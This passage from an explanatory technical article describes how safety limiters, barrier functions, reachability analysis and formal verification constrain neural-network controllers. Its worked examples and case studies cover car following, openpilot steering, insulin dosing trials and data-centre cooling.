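The network performed so badly because cars in its training simulator rarely braked hard. The simulator also always gave the network's own car full braking strength, but in the test the car had only the guaranteed minimum. A second network, trained in traffic where hard braking was common, completed 1,000 test runs without a crash. A mathematical search of its possible inputs still found 11,059 regions in which the network chose a forbidden command. Simulations starting from examples in those regions led to 4,852 crashes in normal traffic and 8,713 when the car ahead braked hard.

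The study also shows that a model can easily differ from the system it describes. In the simulator's original configuration, the "brake" command lowered a target speed by 5 m/s. If the car was travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, "braking" set the target to 15 m/s and the car sped up. The team had to change the configuration and train new networks before the proof could apply.

Even then, the car crashed in some simulations despite braking fully from a state that was safe according to the proof. These crashes happened because the simulator calculated the motion in steps that were too coarse, and they disappeared with finer steps.

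A ModelPlex monitor can also check whether the plant is behaving as the model predicts. Prebet and colleagues originally intended the shield to act only when the plant passed this check. They relaxed the check because, in early experiments, the simulator deviated from the model so often that the shield would have been inactive in most states. On a real road, frequent deviations would be a reason to doubt that the proof applied.

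### Control barrier functions

A switch leaves the network in full control until the last moment and then takes all control away. A control barrier function instead restricts the network gradually as the plant nears the edge of the safe set. It is a function h that is positive inside the set, zero on the edge and negative outside. The filter requires

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As it approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall also approaches zero, so the plant never crosses the edge. For a plant that obeys ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, the rate of change of h is ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u), where ∇h gives the slope of h in each direction. The filter can therefore work out which commands satisfy the condition.

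For the car, h is the gap minus the stopping distance, d − v²/(2b). The gap shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate u, so the condition becomes

u ≤ −b + αbh/v

At the edge of the safe set, h is zero and only full braking is allowed. With α = 10 per second, the highest permitted acceleration at 20 m/s is +2.00 m/s² at 36 m, −1.00 at 35 m and −5.80 at 33.4 m. These values are almost the same as those from the step-by-step calculation. They differ slightly because the barrier condition assumes that the command changes continuously, whereas the car holds each command for 0.1 s. A filter that runs in steps therefore needs a little extra margin.

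The choice of α determines how early the filter acts. With α = 1 per second, it starts to restrict the engine at 60 m and requires braking from 53.3 m. The braking begins earlier and builds up more gradually, but the filter overrides the network in many states where the car is not yet in danger.

If several commands satisfy the condition, the filter sends the one closest to the network's. It finds this command by solving a small optimisation problem, called a quadratic program, at every step:

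minimise ‖u − u_network‖² subject to the barrier condition and the actuator limits

For the car, which has a single command, the filter is a clamp whose upper limit changes with the state. With several commands, the filter changes them together. For example, if two thrusters may supply at most 1 unit of force between them and the network commands 1 unit from each, the nearest permitted command is half a unit from each. Finding the nearest permitted command is quick because the barrier condition is linear in u.

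The problem may have no solution. Suppose the engineers had used the gap itself as h, which describes the state envelope instead of the safe set. The condition would then be v ≤ αd, which does not contain the acceleration, so the filter could not use it to choose a command. With α = 1 per second, a car travelling at 20 m/s would satisfy the condition until the gap shrank to 20 m, by which time it would be too close to stop. The earlier h avoids this because full braking satisfies its condition as long as the car is in the safe set and the brakes are as strong as assumed.

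Limits can also conflict. A car may have to brake for the vehicle ahead and accelerate away from the one behind. Designers can build one filter that accounts for all the limits, but this is expensive and slow to develop. Alternatively, they can rank the limits. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues describe an aircraft system that deals with the most critical threat first, as a pilot would. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and also leave its permitted airspace, the system avoids the ground first, even if the aircraft then crosses the boundary.

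Finding a valid h is usually the hardest step. Some researchers train a neural network to represent h, but they must then show that the network satisfies the barrier condition. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) tried this for a simulated satellite approaching another. An existing verification program took 50 seconds to confirm a barrier network with two layers of eight neurons and about four minutes to confirm one with four layers. For a network with eight layers of 16 neurons, it had no answer after two hours.

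### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis calculates a set that contains every state the plant could enter within a given time. Unlike a simulation of one path, it allows for measurement errors, disturbances and uncertain properties of the plant. Suppose the car's sensors show a speed of 20 m/s and a gap of 36 m, with errors of up to 0.5 m/s and 0.5 m, and braking could be as weak as 5.5 m/s². In the worst case, the car is travelling at 20.5 m/s and needs 38.2 m to stop, but has only 35.5 m. The earlier calculation would still permit almost full acceleration. To cover the worst case, the limiter must command full braking by the time the measured gap falls to 38.7 m.

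The guarantee holds only if the real errors and disturbances stay within the assumed bounds. Wider bounds make the guarantee more credible but enlarge the set of reachable states, so the limiter intervenes more often.

Engineers can do this analysis in advance for all states, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 grid points per variable, a car described by gap and speed needs 10,000 points, and a satellite described by three position and three velocity variables needs a trillion.

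Henzinger and colleagues avoid most of this work by checking a learned barrier function only where the satellite might soon go. At each step, their monitor calculates a region containing every state the satellite could reach within a chosen time. This calculation uses the limits on the controller's thrust and requires no model of the controller itself. If the region touches an unsafe state, the monitor finds the part of the barrier's edge between the current state and the unsafe one and checks the barrier condition there. The barrier network uses ReLU functions, which divide the state space into pieces where the network is linear, so each check requires only a small set of linear inequalities.

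The satellite moves while the monitor is calculating, so the monitor must finish each check within one monitoring interval and look far enough ahead to cover the time the fail-safe needs plus two intervals. In the experiments, the average check took less than 16 ms, and the control interval was 100 ms.

The monitor detects more when it looks further ahead. For an invalid barrier network with 16 layers, it raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs with a 4-second horizon and in 181 with a 20-second horizon. A warning means that the barrier function is wrong somewhere the satellite might go, though it might never have gone there. The team cautions that the fail-safe may act too late if the satellite is already close to the edge of the safe set.

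### Predictive filters with a backup plan

A predictive filter always keeps a plan for reaching safety. When the network proposes a command, the filter simulates it for one step, then looks for a sequence of further commands that would keep the plant inside its state envelope and bring it to the backup set. If the filter finds one, it passes the network's command on and stores the new plan. If it doesn't, it rejects the command and carries out the next step of the stored plan.

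The filter starts with a valid plan and accepts a command only if a valid plan exists afterwards, so it always has one to fall back on. If the planner fails or runs out of time, the stored plan remains valid, whereas a barrier filter needs a separate rule for when its optimization problem has no solution. Engineers don't have to verify the planner, which can even be a neural network, because the filter checks each plan before using it.

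Hobbs, Mote and colleagues describe a simulated 50 kg spacecraft that must stay at least 0.5 km from another and slow down as it approaches. Its planner searches for a series of thrusts that obeys these limits and ends on an orbit that stays clear of the other craft without further thrust. Any state from which the planner finds such a series is safe, so nobody has to describe the safe set in advance.

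A longer plan can reach the backup set from more states, but its predictions become less accurate towards the end. Engineers can shorten the plans by calculating a larger backup set beforehand. The filter checks a plan only at certain points in time. If these are 0.5 s apart, a car travelling at 20 m/s moves 10 m between them, so the filter needs either more closely spaced checks or a margin for what could happen in between.

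Disturbances weaken the guarantee because they can push the plant off the stored plan. To allow for this, the filter can use reachability analysis to calculate a tube of possible paths around the plan and require the whole tube to stay within limits. This takes more computation and rules out some plans that would have worked.

*Reinforcement-learning-inspired Autonomous Flight Envelope Protection*, a paper by Antonakis and Kraïem presented in May 2026, describes a system that also plans ahead, but without a verified backup plan. The learned component is the protection itself, which corrects a human pilot's commands. Antonakis and Kraïem trained a neural network on about six minutes of aggressive flying to predict the motion of a simulated aerobatic aircraft. The protection treats states where the network's predictions are highly uncertain as the region to avoid, so an engineer doesn't have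 to define the usual limits on quantities such as angle of attack. This uncertainty rises sharply in states unlike those in the training data.

Ten times a second, the system predicts the next four seconds of flight and adds corrections to the pilot's aileron, elevator and rudder commands. To keep up this rate, it improves its planned corrections by only one optimisation step each time, so the corrections it applies may not be the best available.

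The researchers tested the system on four recorded sequences of pilot commands. One was gentle, and the protection barely changed it. The other three combined sharp movements of all three controls to make the aircraft stall. The protection kept both the angle of attack and the sideslip angle within 15 degrees, whereas the angle of attack reached as much as 50 degrees without it.

Antonakis and Kraïem left formal validation of the system's stability to later work. The optimisation penalises uncertain states but does not forbid them, so the aircraft could still enter them. Familiar states can also be unsafe. If the training flights contained enough similar stalls for the network to predict them confidently, the uncertainty penalty would not steer the aircraft away from them.

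## Can the range of a network's outputs be proved before use?

The limiters described so far act while the system is running, but engineers can also analyse the network before it goes into service, because a trained network is a fixed formula. If they prove that its output stays inside the output envelope for every input it could receive, a clamp would never change the output as long as the computer works correctly.

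### Bounds built into the network

The simplest proof comes from the network's structure. Suppose the last step of the car's network is

command = −2 + 4 × tanh(z)

where z is the value from the previous layer. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the command lies between −6 and +2 m/s² whatever the weights are.

Karg and Lucia (2020), in *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis*, show how to add a bound after training. They append two ReLU layers that turn the original output u into

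s(u) = max(0, (U − L) − max(0, U − u)) + L

where L and U are the lower and upper limits. With L = −6 and U = 2, these layers do the same as the car's clamp, but inside the network.

Like any fixed clamp, neither method determines which command the network gives in a particular situation. A more useful proof bounds the command over a region of inputs. At 20 m/s, for example, engineers might want to show that the network commands braking of at least 5.8 m/s² at every gap from 33.4 to 35 m. They would then know that the state-dependent limit calculated earlier never has to intervene in that region.

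### Propagating intervals

Interval propagation bounds the output by calculating the smallest and largest possible value at each step of the network. Take a network with two inputs, x1 between −1 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 1:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y = h1 − h2

| Quantity | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | −1 | 2 |
| h1 | 0 | 2 |
| x1 − x2 | −2 | 1 |
| h2 | 0 | 1 |
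| y | −1 | 2 |

The true range of y is 0 to 2. Because x2 is never negative, x1 + x2 is at least as large as x1 − x2, so h1 is at least as large as h2. For y to equal −1, h1 would have to be 0 while h2 is 1, but h2 is 1 only when x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, and then h1 is also 1. The method computes the intervals for h1 and h2 separately, even though both depend on the same inputs, so it combines values that never occur together.

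The result is correct but loose, since y does lie between −1 and 2. But if the lower limit on y were −0.5, the intervals would not be enough to prove that y never falls below it.

### Tightening the bounds

Many current tools propagate linear formulas instead of single numbers. ReLU(v) is never less than v/3, so h1 ≥ (x1 + x2)/3. For values of v between −2 and 1, ReLU(v) never exceeds (v + 2)/3, so h2 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 2)/3. Subtracting the second bound from the first gives y ≥ (2x2 − 2)/3, which is never below −2/3. The bound improves because x1 cancels out.

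Splitting the inputs into small cells also tightens the bounds, because each interval then covers fewer combinations. In the example, cells of width 0.1 give a lower bound of −0.1. Halving the width halves the error but quadruples the number of cells, and this number grows faster with more inputs.

An exact method instead splits the problem into cases by which ReLUs return zero, because the network is linear in each case. If x1 ≥ x2, then y = 2x2. If x1 < x2, then h2 = 0 and y = h1. In both cases, y is between 0 and 2.

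Mixed-integer programming hands this search to an optimisation program. For a neuron with input v and output z, Karg and Lucia use a variable t that must be 0 or 1:

z ≥ v, z ≥ 0, z ≤ v + Mt, z ≤ M(1 − t)

Here M is a constant larger than any value the neuron can take. Setting t = 0 forces z = v, and t = 1 forces z = 0. The program then finds the largest and smallest output over all permitted inputs and all choices of t.

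| Method | Range found for y | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1 to 2 | One pass |
| Linear formulas | −2/3 to 2 | One pass with more arithmetic |
| Intervals on cells of width 0.1 | −0.1 to 2 | 200 passes |
| Splitting the neurons | 0 to 2 | Two cases here, up to 2ⁿ for n neurons |

A network with 300 neurons could have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Tools avoid checking most of them by using branch and bound. They calculate a loose bound for the whole region and stop if it is good enough. Otherwise, they split the region and continue only with the parts still in doubt. In the worst case, the work still grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

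*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) applies a similar idea to networks that choose from a list of actions. The method starts with one cell and splits it only if the network could choose more than one action inside it. Before using the slow verification tool, the method runs the network at the cell's corners. If the corners give different actions, the cell needs splitting and the tool can be skipped.

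Sampling a network's outputs is simpler than proving their range, but it can miss some. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) divides the inputs of a network with 150 neurons into 341,523 cells and looks for every command the network could give in each cell. Trying 100 random points per cell missed one command in one cell. A verification tool called ReluVal found every command in 73 seconds. An older tool, Reluplex, took almost 16 hours and, because of its numerical tolerance, reported three extra commands that occurred just outside the cells.

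### From commands to states

To find out whether the plant stays safe, engineers have to combine the bounds on the network with a model of the plant. Suppose the state x starts between −1 and 1, the next state is x + 0.5u, and the network has learned u = −x. The next state then lies between −0.5 and 0.5. An analysis that uses only the bounds on u, −1 and 1, gives a range of −1.5 to 1.5, so it cannot rule out the state leaving its original range.

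Dividing the state range into half-unit cells restores much of the lost connection between state and command. For x between 0.5 and 1, the command is between −1 and −0.5, so the next state is between 0 and 0.75. Treating the other three cells the same way gives a range of −0.75 to 0.75 for all four. This lies inside the original range, so the plant's state can never leave the original range.

Karg and Lucia used this argument with exact bounds. Their network had ten hidden neurons and imitated a predictive controller, which plans several steps ahead by solving an optimisation problem. The plant had two state variables and a command limited to the range −1 to 1. One calculation showed that every state in a chosen starting set leads back into that set. Another showed that after six steps the plant is always in a smaller region where the controller is stable. The second calculation contains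 six copies of the network, so it has 60 yes-or-no variables.

The paper describes the two variables as a position and a velocity driven by an acceleration, but its printed matrices describe an oscillator. The guarantee applies only to the oscillator equations.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

Julian and Kochenderfer also analysed a simplified collision-avoidance system that advises a pilot to climb or descend, loosely based on an early prototype of ACAS X. It used nine networks with 100 hidden neurons each. Once a second, the system chose one of nine advisories, such as "do not climb" or "climb at least 1,500 ft/min". Every output was therefore valid, and safety depended entirely on when the system gave each one.

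The team divided the possible encounters into 3.65 million cells by relative altitude, climb rate, time until the aircraft lost horizontal separation, and previous advisory. Reluplex checked whether each advisory was possible in each cell. These checks took 32.8 million queries and 175 hours of processor time. A second program then worked forward from 40 seconds before the loss of separation, assuming that any advisory possible in a cell could occur anywhere in it.

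The analysis proved that the aircraft would always be more than 100 ft apart vertically when horizontal separation ended. It assumed that the other aircraft flew level and that the pilot responded at once, with an acceleration of at most g/3. When the team allowed accelerations up to g/2, the proof failed. This failure does not show that a collision would occur, because the analysis includes some states the aircraft could never reach.

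The proof also failed when the pilot could respond up to three seconds late. The team identified a plausible failure in which the pilot climbs past the other aircraft before acting on an old instruction to descend. By then the system has reversed its advice, and the cycle repeats. Preventing the system from reversing its advice more than once restored the guarantee.

A yes-or-no analysis rejects a system even if the dangerous outcome is extremely unlikely. Katz and colleagues therefore add probabilities to the plant model and calculate an upper bound on the chance of reaching an unsafe state. The bound is useful only if the probabilities in the model are realistic.

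### What verification tools could handle in 2025 and 2026

An annual competition tests verification tools on the same problems and comparable hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 30 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor.

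The table shows the best result on four of the 2026 sets. A tool solves a problem by proving the property or finding an input that violates it.

| Problem set | Network size | Inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 300 neurons, about 13,000 parameters | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 parameters | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
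| Road-image generators with a distance estimator | 0.5 to 68 million parameters | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

Three tools solved every ACAS Xu problem within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. When researchers first attempted these problems, some took days and others never finished. The image generators have far more parameters, but each of their problems covers only a small range of five inputs. The CIFAR-100 problems concern small changes to individual pictures, and their designers had removed the easiest problems.

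Most of the problems concern a single evaluation of a network. For the control tasks, the designers merged the controller, the plant's dynamics and a certificate (a learned function that marks out a safe set) into one network. The tools then checked the certificate across a whole bounded state space and found it valid in six cases and invalid in the other six. A valid certificate also covers every later step, as long as the model of the plant is right.

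By 2026, it was feasible to prove the output range of low-dimensional controllers with a few hundred neurons, but size alone does not predict how hard a network is to verify. In Henzinger and colleagues' satellite experiments, a verification program failed on a barrier network that had fewer neurons than the ACAS Xu networks.

The tools can be wrong. Eight of the 13 had at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample in the main part of the 2026 competition. α,β-CROWN had one, and NeuralSAT had 94. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they discover a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. They hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

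Rounding is also a problem because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic. A processor rounds every result, and two processors may round differently. Engineers can allow for this by requiring a small margin between the proven bound and the limit.

### Proof and run-time check compared

A proof and a run-time check protect against different events.

| Event | Proof of the network's output range | Independent clamp on the command |
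|---|---|---|
| A hardware fault changes a weight | No longer applies | Still limits the command |
| The input leaves the analysed region | Gives no bound | Still limits the command |
| Engineers retrain the network | Needs repeating | Needs no change if the limits still suit the plant |
| The network gives a wrong command of ordinary size | Can rule it out, if engineers specify what is wrong in each region | Misses it |

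A hardware fault can break even a bound built into the network. The last step of Karg and Lucia's clamp adds L, which is −6 for the car. If a stray particle flips the sign bit of that number, the network adds +6 instead, and its output range becomes +6 to +14 m/s². A separate limiter on unaffected hardware would reduce any of these commands to +2 m/s².

How likely an input is to leave the analysed region depends on the kind of input. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), an international standard on mathematical proofs about networks, distinguishes local from global properties. A local property might state that a network still recognises a car when someone rotates one particular photograph by up to 5 degrees. It gives no guarantee for other photographs, and a camera in service constantly produces new ones. Engineers can state global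 properties more easily for collision avoidance, where each input is a physical quantity with a known range. A simple run-time check can then trip if a measurement falls outside the analysed ranges, where the proof no longer applies.

Retraining changes a network's weights, so engineers have to repeat any analysis that depended on them. The NF-15B's networks kept learning in flight, so an analysis of their weights at take-off would have become outdated almost at once. A bound by construction can still cover such a network, because limiting both the weights and the inputs also limits the weighted sum.

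## How are limits applied to networks that steer cars, dose insulin and run cooling plants?

A network that drives from camera images has too many possible inputs for a proof to cover them all. Openpilot, a driver-assistance program from comma.ai, contains such a network, and its developers rely on a separate device to check each command before it reaches the car. Insulin pumps and cooling plants act more slowly, so their limiters must also account for effects that appear minutes or hours after a command.

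### Steering a car with openpilot

Openpilot keeps a production car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead, while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over (Level 2 automation). A computer added to the car runs the network and works out a path. Other software converts the path into steering, acceleration and braking commands. These pass through the panda, an interface with its own small processor, before they enter the wiring that connects the car's electronic units.

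The panda stores a variable that records whether openpilot may control the car. According to comma.ai's *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, the driver sets this variable by turning on cruise control and clears it by cancelling cruise control or pressing the brake. While it is clear, the panda blocks openpilot's control messages. Users may change the network because the panda's checks do not depend on it. E-Gas divides the work in the same way, and comma.ai likewise classes the network's computer as QM. However, the panda's processor does not meet ASIL D, the grade of the monitor in Palazzetti's drivetrain.

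The panda also limits the commands it lets through. Openpilot's current documentation page, *Safety*, requires that the car never change its path too quickly for the driver to react safely. The table combines this steering limit with limits that comma.ai set for new car models in 2018.

| Quantity | Limit | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Time for maximum steering to move the car 1 m sideways | 0.9 s | Current |
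| Acceleration | +2 m/s² | 2018 |
| Braking | −3.5 m/s² | 2018 |
| Extra torque a driver needs to correct the steering | Less than 3 Nm | 2018 |

Each car brand needs its own version of the checks because cars accept different kinds of command. If a car accepts steering torque commands, for example, the panda can limit the torque, how fast it changes, and how strongly it opposes the driver's steering.

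Openpilot's 0.9 s comes from two international standards, ISO 11270 for lane keeping and ISO 15622 for adaptive cruise control. iTeh's *Intelligent transport systems*, a summary of ISO 11270, gives example limits of 3 m/s² for sideways acceleration and 5 m/s³ for its rate of change. A car that accelerated sideways at 3 m/s² from the start would move 1 m in 0.82 s. If the acceleration built up to that limit at 5 m/s³, the same movement would take 1.10 s. Openpilot's figure lies between these two times.

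A driver who starts to correct after 0.9 s may still be too late to stay in the lane. In a lane 3.5 m wide, a centred car 1.8 m wide has 0.85 m on each side, so by then it has crossed the line. It is also moving sideways at about 2.2 m/s, and will drift another 0.8 m before a correction of 3 m/s² stops that motion. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* puts human response time at a fraction of a second at best, and possibly tens of seconds in complex situations. The limit therefore helps most when a sudden pull on the wheel alerts an attentive driver. Openpilot also monitors drivers and alerts them when it detects distraction.

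The braking limit reduces the harm from a false detection, but it also prevents emergency braking. At 3.5 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 57 m to stop, compared with 33 m at the 6 m/s² in the earlier examples. Braking may also be limited in how quickly it builds up. batpilot's *Hyundai longitudinal tuning*, which documents a modified version of openpilot, cites ISO 15622 for a limit of 5 m/s³ below 5 m/s and 2.5 m/s³ above 20 m/s. At 2.5 m/s³, the brakes take 1.4 s to reach 3.5 m/s², which adds about 14 m to the stopping distance. To stop for an obstacle 60 m away, the driver has to brake harder than openpilot is allowed to.

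Comma.ai treats doing nothing as a safe option in a Level 2 system. The driver can rely on openpilot not to jerk the wheel or continue after the driver has pressed the brake, but must never rely on it to take an action. If the network misses a stationary obstacle, only the driver can prevent the collision.

The car's own electronics provide another layer of limits. Comma.ai tells developers to send only messages that the manufacturer designed for driver assistance, because the car already restricts what those messages can do. The company then injected faulty commands in tests and added the panda's limits. Some limits are approximate. For one car model, the programmers chose a steering-rate limit of 25 degrees per second, although they suspected that the car's real limit depends on the total change in angle over a longer time.

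Anyone can modify openpilot's code, including the safety checks. Comma.ai forbids modified versions from weakening the driver monitoring or the checks on excessive commands. If developers change the safety code, their version must still pass the full set of safety tests and may not use the openpilot name. Comma.ai bans violators and their users from its servers, but the modified software can still run in a car. Comma.ai's two safety pages explain the limits but give no rates of interventions or accidents, so they don't show how well the limits work on the road.

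### Trials of neural networks that dose insulin

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An automated delivery system reads a glucose sensor and commands a pump, typically every five minutes. Trials report the percentage of time glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL (3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L). Low glucose is a more urgent danger than high glucose because it can cause seizures and loss of consciousness.

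Researchers at the University of Virginia built a network to dose insulin in place of their existing controller, which uses a model to predict glucose and plan doses. The trial protocol, *Adaptive Motif-Based Control (AMBC)* (2023), lists three earlier randomised trials of the existing controller. Fifteen adults used each system for 18 hours, in random order, under supervision in a hotel, with the same meals and activities. The University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) reports that the network needed a sixth of the computation that the existing controller did, which makes it easier to run on a pump.

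A later trial, *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025), tested a small network called AIDANET at home, comparing a week on it with a week of each participant's usual care. Participants did not tell the system about their meals for most of the AIDANET week. The table's figures for the hotel trial come from a 2026 review, *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*.

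| | Hotel trial | Home trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 15 | 6 |
| Time on the network | 18 hours | 7 days |
| Comparison | Original controller | Usual care |
| Time at 70–180 mg/dL, network | 86.1% | 66.4% |
| Time at 70–180 mg/dL, comparison | 87.5% | 63.3% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL, network | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL, comparison | 1.8% | 0.9% |

In the hotel trial, the difference in time in range was about 15 minutes out of 18 hours. But ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Neural-net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)* notes that the trial was too small to test formally whether the network was no worse than the original. In the home trial, participants spent about ten more minutes a day below 70 mg/dL with the network. There were no serious adverse events, but six people are too few to show whether that increase was due to chance or whether rare dangerous doses would occur.

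People also provided much of the protection. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety and Feasibility Testing of a Smaller Network Version of AIDANET (MiniNET)* describes a hotel session of about 36 hours before the week at home, where staff monitored participants remotely. Each participant also needed a companion who knew the emergency procedures and lived with them or about 30 minutes away. The results therefore apply to the network under supervision. The registry entries for the two trials do not give numerical dose limits, so readers cannot tell from the results how much such limits contributed.

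The neural network AIDANET gave insulin doses close to those of the algorithm it replaced. The systematic review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports that 99% of AIDANET's small automatic doses differed from the original algorithm's by less than 0.0317 units. The doses did not differ when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. For someone whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL per unit, 0.0317 units corresponds to only 1.6 mg/dL. But an excess of that size every five minutes for two hours would add up to 0.76 units, or 38 mg/dL.

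### Why a limit on each dose is not enough

Suppose the doses are larger, with a limit of 0.3 units every five minutes, and a faulty network commands the maximum for two hours. Each dose would lower glucose by 15 mg/dL, but the 24 doses total 7.2 units, which could lower it by 360 mg/dL if nothing opposed the insulin. As in the simulated artificial pancreas of Phan and colleagues, the pump cannot remove insulin it has delivered, and much of that insulin has yet to act when glucose starts to fall.

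A limit on active insulin, also called insulin on board, takes earlier doses into account. The controller estimates the active amount by adding up past doses, each multiplied by the share that has not yet acted:

active insulin = Σ (dose × share still to act)

The limiter then allows

next dose ≤ the smaller of (dose limit) and (active-insulin limit − active insulin)

Suppose each dose wears off evenly over four hours and the active-insulin limit is 2 units. The first seven doses pass unchanged. The limiter cuts the eighth to 0.075 units. After that, it allows only enough insulin to replace what wears off, about 0.05 to 0.06 units every five minutes. The table gives the amounts just after a dose.

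| Time since first dose | Delivered, dose limit only | Still active, dose limit only | Delivered, both limits | Still active, both limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2.1 units | 2.0 units | 2.1 units | 2.0 units |
| 60 minutes | 3.9 units | 3.4 units | 2.4 units | 2.0 units |
| 115 minutes | 7.2 units | 5.5 units | 3.0 units | 2.0 units |

If the pump stopped after the last dose, the insulin still active could lower glucose by another 274 mg/dL with the dose limit alone, but by only 100 mg/dL with both limits. That can still be too much for someone whose glucose is already 120 mg/dL. A better limit depends on glucose:

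active-insulin limit = (glucose − target) ÷ fall per unit

If the target is 110 mg/dL and each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, the limit is 2.8 units at 250 mg/dL and 1 unit at 160 mg/dL. At or below the target, the limit is zero, so this simple version stops the pump.

The calculation depends on the assumed effect of insulin. If exercise increased the drop in glucose per unit of insulin from 50 to 80 mg/dL, 2.8 units could take glucose from 250 to 26 mg/dL. The controller also has to estimate active insulin from recorded doses, so it would miss an injection the user had not entered. A glucose sensor that reads too high would raise the limit when it should be lower.

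Meals cause the opposite problem, since a person who needs one unit for every 10 g of carbohydrate needs 6 units for a 60 g meal. The limit must rise after a meal, but a fully automatic system must first detect the meal. Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, tested a network that detected 83.3% of meals, on average 25.9 minutes after they began. About one in six of its detections was false. If each detection raised the active-insulin limit, the limiter would sometimes allow ordinary-sized insulin doses for meals nobody had eaten.

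Conventional open-source systems also give repeated small doses to deliver insulin earlier after a meal. According to *Fully closed-loop systems*, they reduce the background supply at the same time. This offsets part of the extra insulin, whereas the faulty network in the example keeps adding more.

Glucose-responsive insulin can provide another limit after it leaves the pump, because its rate of delivery depends on the actual glucose level. *An AI embedded Wearable Dual Closed Loop Insulin* (2026) describes an experimental wearable system that combines this insulin with a network that predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. In principle, the insulin can reduce the harm from a wrong prediction without relying on the same software.

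### Cooling data centres

In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind introduced a learned system that recommended settings for data-centre cooling equipment, and operators decided whether to apply them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that this arrangement saved around 40% of cooling energy. But operators found that applying the recommendations took too much effort, so in 2018 Google gave a newer version direct control.

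*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that controlled cooling in data centres. Every five minutes, the system collected readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how possible combinations of settings would affect temperature and future energy use. The system discarded combinations whose predicted effects were uncertain. It then searched the remaining combinations that met the operators' safety limits for the one with the lowest predicted energy use.

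The cloud computer sent the chosen settings to the data centre, where the local control system checked them against its own limits before applying them. If the learned system violated a safety constraint, control switched automatically and smoothly to a neutral state. Operators could also take over at any time and return the plant to its conventional rules.

During the first nine months, the reported improvement in cooling efficiency rose from 12% to about 30%. Gamble and Gao compared the system with the data centres' past performance, so changes in equipment or operating conditions could have affected the result. They restricted the system to a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings in return for safety and reliability. They did not report how often the local checks rejected an action or how often the fallback took over.

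### From data centres to other buildings

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues later adapted the approach to a university campus and a building with shops, flats and a clinic (*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). Every five minutes, their system chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and which machines to run. The ordinary building controller could check and change these settings before they reached the equipment.

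The team worked with the building company Trane and the facility managers to set two kinds of limit. The 59 limits on commands were absolute, and the system considered only settings that met them. The other 24 concerned later measurements, such as temperatures, so the system had to predict whether a command would break them. It used a group of networks and allowed an action only if

average prediction + α × spread of the predictions ≤ limit

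where α sets the degree of caution. Suppose water must stay below 8 °C and α is 1. An action with an average prediction of 7.6 °C and a spread of 0.2 °C passes, because the sum is 7.8 °C. One with an average of 7.4 °C and a spread of 0.8 °C fails, even though its average is lower.

This check works only if the networks have learned what the actions do. In the historical data, the conventional controller had kept many settings constant, and networks trained on those data often made predictions that did not depend on those settings. The spread among such predictions can be small even when they are wrong. Luo and colleagues tested whether changing a setting moved the prediction in the direction and by the amount that cooling engineers expected, and changed the networks' design when it did not.

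Writing down the limits was also difficult. Facility managers could usually recognise an unacceptable situation but had never had to define every one mathematically. Some combinations of command limits left no permitted action, and some limits on measurements were so tight that the conventional controller violated them too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the system returned control to the conventional rules when it found no safe action.

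The experiments lasted three months at each site, with the learned and conventional controllers running on alternate days. The team excluded the two hours after each handover and compared periods with similar weather and cooling demand. The learned controller used about 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use building. It kept measurements within their limits most of the time, about as often as the conventional controller did, so the predictive check did not prevent every violation.

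The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high demand, when the equipment had less spare capacity. Sensors also drifted, and their readings jumped after recalibration, which made the limits on measurements less reliable.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* counts these experiments as reinforcement learning but finds too little evidence to count Google's data-centre system, which may have used predictive control instead. Luo and colleagues describe the two algorithms as similar. The distinction matters little for how limits are applied, since both systems used neural networks to predict the effects of actions and restricted which actions they could choose.

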